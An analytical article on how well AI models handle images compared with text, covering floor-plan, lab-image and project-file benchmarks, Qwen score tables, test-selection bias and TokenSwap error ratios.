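### Drawing floor plans as well as people

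Gemini 4 Carbon now matches the human score of 0.586 on Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests drawing floor plans from photographs. When Andon Labs released the test in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 0.362. A straight line through the successive top scores rises by about 0.04 a month.

Some newer models scored lower than earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.336, slightly below GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, down from its predecessor's 0.245.

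The score compares which rooms connect to which. Half of it is the overlap between the connections in the agent's plan (A) and the true ones (B):

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If an apartment has five doorways and the agent draws four of them plus one that does not exist, four connections appear in both plans and six appear in at least one, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. The other half of the score covers the number of doors in each room, how connected the plan is overall, the numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. None of the six parts measures the size or shape of a room, so a plan can score well and be badly out of proportion.

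The tie is uncertain for two reasons. The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those 12 may have been harder or easier than the rest. The agents also carry notes on typical layouts from one apartment to the next. A note that bathrooms usually open off a hallway would help with any apartment, whatever the photographs show. A baseline without the photographs would show how much of the 0.586 comes from such knowledge.

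### Laboratory images and project files

Two tests from the second half of 2026 use images that people work with in their jobs, and the best models fail many of the tasks in both. The tests are too new to show a trend.

VIALS has 161 questions about images such as gels, microscope pictures and plasmid maps, chosen to resemble what biotech scientists look at during experiments. In August, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues reported that leading models could not interpret the images accurately, which they attributed to limits in both specialist knowledge and visual reasoning. In November, Artificial Analysis ran the questions, giving models tools to run code and inspect images. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts, as scoring required, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101.

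The strict rule lowers the scores, but not by much for the leading models. GPT-6 Astra got about three quarters of the questions right at least once and 63% right every time, so its single-attempt accuracy must be between those figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro also got about three quarters right at least once, but only 45% right every time.

One question requires reading the molecular weight of a faint spot on a gel from a scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the positions of the marks on the scale, calculated a weight of about 48.7 and correctly answered 40 to 50. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the gel over 27 turns and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it had measured from the printed label beside the spot.

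Claude Sonnet 5.5's method affects how to interpret the scores, because a program outputs its measurements as text. Even a model that cannot take in images can use a program to find the dark bands in a gel and then reason from the numbers, though it would struggle to notice that an arrow points at the spot and not at the label. Its correct answers would be evidence of good programming and knowledge of gels, so a VIALS-AA score is not a pure measure of sight for any model that has the tools.

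In the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, agents turn visual project files into a finished product, such as a report or a marked-up drawing. Experts wrote about 70 grading criteria per task and gave each a weight. Artificial Analysis divides them into basic checks that models should pass and harder "Climb" criteria, which are meant to separate strong models. The headline score uses only the Climb criteria, counted by weight.

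Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. The score leaves out everything that models were expected to get right, so 57% does not mean that 43% of Claude Fable 5.2's work was wrong. Not all of the difficulty is visual. The hardest outputs were Word documents and text files, on which no model scored above 52%, so writing up the findings may be as much of an obstacle as reading the drawings.

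### Progress in text over the same months

Text ability was improving during the same period, and by a similar amount on most tests. The pair of 27-billion-parameter models from Alibaba allows a fairly clean comparison, because the size stayed the same. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so the last column of the table gives the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the newer model covered:

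share = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

The rows are all the tests that Qwen's model card lists as general text or general image tests.

| Test | Input | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Text | 83.9 | 90.3 | 40% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | Text | 69.1 | 79.5 | 34% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Text | 87.8 | 89.2 | 11% |
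| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Text | 24.0 | 30.8 | 9% |
| BabyVision | Images | 28.9 | 65.7 | 52% |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVision) | Images | 85.1 | 90.0 | 33% |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | Images | 78.4 | 83.7 | 25% |
| Documents (OmniDocBench) | Images | 89.4 | 91.1 | 16% |
| Everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) | Images | 84.1 | 85.9 | 11% |
| Visual judgement for robots (ERQA) | Images | 62.5 | 65.5 | 8% |

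The median is 23% for the four text tests and 20% for the six image tests. Of these results, only BabyVision's suggests that vision was gaining on text.

Between Alibaba's February and August tables, the top score from any developer rose from 37.5% to 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard text test, and from 70.5% to 77.8% on ERQA, a hard image test. Each gain closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year.

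Claude Opus 4.6 beat Qwen3.8-27B on Humanity's Last Exam, 40.0% to 30.8%, but lost to it on BabyVision, 12.6% to 65.7%. Skill with language evidently does not automatically bring skill with pictures, and a developer can improve one without much change in the other.

Leaderboard rankings don't show whether models' visual ability is catching up with their text ability. Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen 3.8 Max ranked second in Vision Arena and fifth in Text Arena, two leaderboards based on people's votes on models' answers. A rank only compares a model with its rivals, so a model could rank first in vision even if every model handled images much worse than text.

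### Why the newest tests always look bad

People who track visual ability through newly published tests will underestimate it, because researchers tend to build new tests from tasks that current models fail. Suppose a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 picture questions correctly, and researchers make a test from the 1,000 it missed. If 600 of those are beyond the model and it gets the other 400 right half the time, it will score about 20% on the new test, even though it still gets 90% of the original questions right.

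The same method can also exaggerate later progress. Another model might also get 90% of the original questions right but miss different ones. It would score close to 90% on the new test and look like a large advance, although it is no better overall.

Real tests use milder versions of this. Lin and colleagues wrote PerceptionBench's questions after studying the mistakes of leading models, and Su and colleagues removed the questions from HumanSightBench that models found easy. The Climb criteria do something similar within each task. BabyVision largely avoids the problem, so rising scores on it are more informative than rising scores on a test of known failures would be. Text tests are affected too, since Humanity's Last Exam was also designed to be hard for AI.

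Developers stop reporting tests once models have solved them. Stanford HAI notes that models now reach top scores within months on tests that researchers had expected to stay hard for years. In February, Alibaba's results for Qwen3.5 included CountBench, OCRBench and RefCOCO, all with scores above 90%. By August, Alibaba had replaced all three in its table with harder tests of much the same skills.

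| Skill | February test | Qwen3.5 | August test | Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | CountBench | 97.2 | CountQA | 82.4 |
| Reading text in images (English) | OCRBench | 93.1 | OCR-Bench-V2 | 74.2 |
| Finding a described object | RefCOCO | 92.3 | RefAdv-S | 80.2 |

Scores for Alibaba's models fell in every row between February and August, mainly because the test pictures were more crowded and awkward. In counting, the scores went from 97.2 to 82.4, and then to 22.9 on HumanSightBench, though the last two belong to the same model.

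Old models also become unavailable, so researchers cannot always fill in the missing scores. Roboflow keeps the previous version of its evaluation online partly because it covers models that nobody can run any more.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Paired tests avoid most of these problems, because the text and image versions of a question are equally old and went through the same selection. They show a smaller gap in newer models. On TokenSwap, which replaces words with pictures, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two years newer, lost 6.2. On printed competition mathematics, the 2026 models that Lau, Nguyen and Low tested scored only two or three points lower on images than on text.

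But a gap in points has to shrink when the text score nears 100%. The error rates on TokenSwap make this visible:

| Model | Errors from text | Errors with pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 30.7% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 8.6% | 3.6 |

Both error rates fell by 72%, but the newer model is still about three and a half times as likely to be wrong when it has to recognise pictures as when it does not. The two models come from different developers, so the match between the percentages is partly luck. It agrees, however, with the Qwen results, where image and text scores mostly improved at a similar pace.

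The difference in points is more useful for deciding whether to send a model a picture, because it shows how many more answers the model gets wrong with one, now about 6 in 100, down from 22. The ratio better shows whether developers have fixed whatever makes vision weaker than language, and it has hardly changed.

The comparison with people is also mixed. Models approach or match people on BabyVision and Blueprint-Bench 2, but GPT-6 Astra is about 40 points behind them on Humanity's Sixth Sense. The way researchers select questions can explain why a test has so many that are hard for models. It can't explain why people find those questions easy, unless the researchers also selected for that, as Su and colleagues did by keeping only questions that three people had answered correctly.

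Models still read analogue clocks poorly, even though the task involves no crowded scenes or trick pictures. Stanford HAI reports that the best model on ClockBench, GPT-5.4, read them correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Gemini Deep Think had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad the year before. Developers have trained away other narrow, well-publicised failures like this one, so the score may soon improve. On the evidence so far, the gap closes quickly for a skill once developers work on it directly, but scores on broader tests of photographs, charts and documents rise no faster than scores on text.
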